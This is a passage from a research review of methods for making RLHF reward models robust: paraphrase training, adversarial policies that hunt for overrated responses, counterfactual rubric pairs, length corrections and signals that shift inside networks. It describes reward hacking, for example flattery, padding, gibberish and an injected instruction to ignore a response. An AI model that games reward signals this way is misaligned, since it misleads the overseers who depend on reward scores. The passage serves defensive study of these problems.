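Gemini 3 Flash compared responses from the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. With a weak KL penalty, it preferred the policy from the most strongly trained combined reward model 46.5% of the time and the policy from the ordinary one 42.5% of the time; the rest were ties. With a penalty twice as strong, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The advantage is small but statistically significant. It probably doesn't come from greater accuracy, because this combined reward model predicted held-out preferences less well than the ordinary one.

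The researchers regard the lower drift as a sign of less exploitation, but the evidence is indirect. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not what it has moved towards. A policy can move a long way by becoming more accurate, or a short way by adding a little flattery to every response. A less informative reward model would also cause less drift, since the policy would have less to learn from it. (The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before training, so a simple difference in scale is unlikely to be the reason.)

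Gemini's preferences are more direct evidence, but they may depend on some of the same unendorsed signals as the reward models' scores. A better test of exploitation would be to have people rate the policies' responses, and to check whether high-scoring responses are good and whether responses have become longer or more flattering.

### Training on paraphrases

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) got better results from paraphrases. They first built a test by altering the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The changes range from obvious ones, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text, to invisible ones, such as replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet.

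In the benchmark's maths questions, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model can identify the correct solution by its format. When the researchers swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

To train a more robust reward model, they had a language model paraphrase each training response and minimised

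(score of response − human rating)² + 10 × (score of response − score of paraphrase)²

The table compares this reward model with one trained without the second term.

| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
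| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between responses, paraphrase training cut the drop in accuracy between original and altered text from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On the safety questions, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered text, so the smaller gap between them is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell there because their training data had no dedicated safety examples.

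Training on paraphrases helped with changes very different from paraphrasing. In one, the researchers put the better response before the user's prompt and added an instruction to ignore that response. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 28.2%, compared with 65.8% for the paraphrase-trained model. On Chat Hard, however, the training barely reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing itself, from 6.6 points to 6.4.

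Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and trained policies on the chosen responses. Two language-model judges preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of comparisons with those from the ordinary one.

### Why the two paraphrase results differ

Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave weak and inconsistent protection. A likely reason is that they searched for edits that fool a particular reward model, whereas Wu and colleagues chose their changes in advance and applied the same ones to every model. Training on paraphrases covers the usual variations in wording, but a search can find unusual ones. Feather and colleagues also found that random changes were a poor substitute for adversarial ones in their image experiments.

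The strength of the training may matter too. Tamber and colleagues aimed for settings that predicted held-out preferences better than ordinary training did, whereas Wu and colleagues accepted a loss of 2 to 6 points of accuracy on the original text. Stronger paraphrase training might therefore have done better against the search while losing some accuracy.

Neither team ran the other's test, so it is unclear which difference matters most. For now, paraphrase training looks useful against ordinary variation in wording but unreliable against a determined attacker. Training a policy falls between these two cases because, like an attack, it is a search for high scores, but it has to start from responses the policy would plausibly write.

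### Training a policy to find overrated responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a policy as the attacker. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models: the target R₁ and a second one, R₂. It trains the policy to maximise

R₁(response) − λ R₂(response)

as long as R₁ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt. With λ around 10, the policy looks for responses that the target likes and the other reward model strongly dislikes.

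Human annotators checked 50 attacks on each of three large public reward models, comparing the policy's response with an ordinary one that the reward model had scored lower. They agreed that the reward model had made a mistake in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, compared with between 13% and 20% for an older attack that swaps words for synonyms. The responses had faults that any reader would notice. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation.

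Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and an adversarial one marked as rejected. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the resulting reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking began. The process took three times as much computing as normal training. Adding more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

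Adv-RM depends on disagreement between the two reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss responses that both overrate. This is a serious limitation for unendorsed signals, because two models trained on the same preference data can both learn them. If long responses tend to win in that data, both models will probably learn to favour length, and the attacker then gains nothing by writing long responses. In one set of experiments, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data. The method is therefore better at finding one model's quirks, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs, than at finding predictive patterns in the data.

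*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids using a second reward model. Its method, REFORM, takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy trained to write preferred responses, and uses the reward model being tested to steer the choice among them towards a low score. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. REFORM produces bad responses with high scores in the same way, using a policy trained on reversed preferences.

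They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, and kept the variants that reversed its ranking. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and another from 73,907 to 81,297. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on the first dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the second, a loss of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512.

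Pathmanathan and Huang tested the reward models on padded, repetitive and misspelled responses, and on responses with harmful words in capitals. REFORM reduced the average loss of accuracy, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on the responses with capitals. The pairs it adds are useful only if their labels are correct, and no person checked them. For example, a steered policy can produce a refusal so garbled that a low score is reasonable.

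### Teaching a reward model what should matter

Another approach starts from the signals that should affect a score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the properties that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. Its method, Crome, then adds two kinds of training pair.

For one kind, the language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in a single property while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the other kind, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

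−½ [ log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d) ]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by one point. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so scoring the longer or better-formatted one higher increases the loss.

Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's choice 21.9% of the time. The rest were ties.

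The gain in robustness is smaller than it appears from these figures. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench themselves and used it to test a version of Crome in which an openly available language model wrote the new answers. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the altered text, but it also rose from 80.6% to 85.2% on the original text, so the gap shrank only from 20.6 to 17.3 points. Crome mostly made the reward model more accurate overall, and somewhat less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

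The researchers also tried replacing the unrelated-question pairs with paraphrases labelled as ties. Training with paraphrases worked better than training without ties, but training with the unrelated-question pairs gave better results on RewardBench. They argue that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and that paraphrases don't vary in the same ways as real answers.

Tied pairs are useful against signals that people can't perceive, because any pattern that sways the score in an unrelated-question pair adds to the loss, even if nobody has identified it. But a reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score and still use length or a hidden pattern to choose between relevant ones, which benchmark accuracy would not reveal.

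### A length correction that passed its test

Developers can also adjust a reward model's scores without changing the model. One method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and response length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models. On responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction seemed to have worked.

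That figure mixes responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original. On school maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer responses, and the four strongest did so more than before the correction.

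Correcting a reward model's scores for length can create a bias. Suppose a model scores two answers to a factual question, 50 and 100 words long, at 1 point each, and two essays, 400 and 450 words long, at 3 points each. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but across all four responses, the best-fitting line of score against length rises by 0.28 points for every 50 words. Subtracting this line removes the overall correlation, but it also puts the 100-word answer 0.28 points behind the 50-word one, so best-of-N selection will favour the shorter answer for no good reason.

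When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose the best of many responses, length-adjusted quality on AlpacaEval fell for two of the reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one of the reward models.

A correction can also cause harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama policy. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The penalty probably discouraged hedging because hedging takes extra words.

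### A signal that moved inside the network

A network can also keep using a signal by representing it differently. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using an image classifier rather than a reward model. They trained it to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so it could learn to use the background instead of the bird.

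The researchers found the direction in the network's internal activity that best represented the background, v, and added a penalty to the loss:

λ × (rate at which the output changes along v)²

When the direction v stayed fixed during training, the output stopped depending on it, but the network began to represent the background along other directions, which the penalty didn't cover. This happened because using the background still improved performance on the training images.

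Recomputing v during training largely solved the problem. Updating it every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%. Without any penalty, accuracy was 51.6%.

Another method removed the information about the background that a linear detector could use at one layer. A new linear detector then scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a more flexible detector scored above 0.98, and linear detectors could identify the background again two layers later.

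Reward models might behave in the same way if developers penalise a direction for length or agreement during training. The linear corrections in *One Bias After Another* don't carry this particular risk, because the reward model doesn't keep learning after the correction. Some evidence from language models is also encouraging. Fel and colleagues used a similar penalty on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while training them on preference pairs that encourage sycophancy. Sycophancy fell, and a newly fitted linear detector could still find the signal inside the models.

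### Telling whether a signal is gone

Robust training can lead to three different outcomes, and the usual test, which repeats the original measurement, can confuse them:

| Outcome | Original test | Wider tests |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is no longer used | No effect on the score | No effect with new prompts, stronger edits or a trained policy |
| The signal is used less | A smaller effect, or more edits needed | A determined search still finds the effect |
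| The signal has moved | No effect on the score | The effect returns in other responses or other internal directions, or a related signal grows |

Tamber and colleagues' results fit the second outcome, since most attacks took longer but many still succeeded. Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds of training, which could fit any of the three outcomes because the attack searches only for responses on which two reward models disagree.

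Finding a signal inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. With one form of the penalty, the bird classifier still represented the background but no longer relied on it, while with another it stopped representing the background at all. Fel and colleagues therefore measure a signal's effect on the output separately from whether detectors can find it. They first test the original detector, then fit a new one, try a more flexible type, move to another layer and finally use another model. If only the original detector fails, the signal has probably moved.

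Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether the correction improves the policy, even with a perfect measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues prove that with the same reward model, correction and test data, the result can be a real improvement, a shift to another bias or an overcorrection, depending on the policy's starting model. For instance, one starting model's responses may be long because they are repetitive, and another's because they explain what is uncertain. A length penalty would improve the first model and make the second overconfident, but the scores on the fixed test data would be the same in both cases.

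They therefore recommend checking the responses of policies trained from at least two starting models. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias was gone. For twelve of the methods, the evidence showed that the resulting responses had improved, but not whether other biases had grown.
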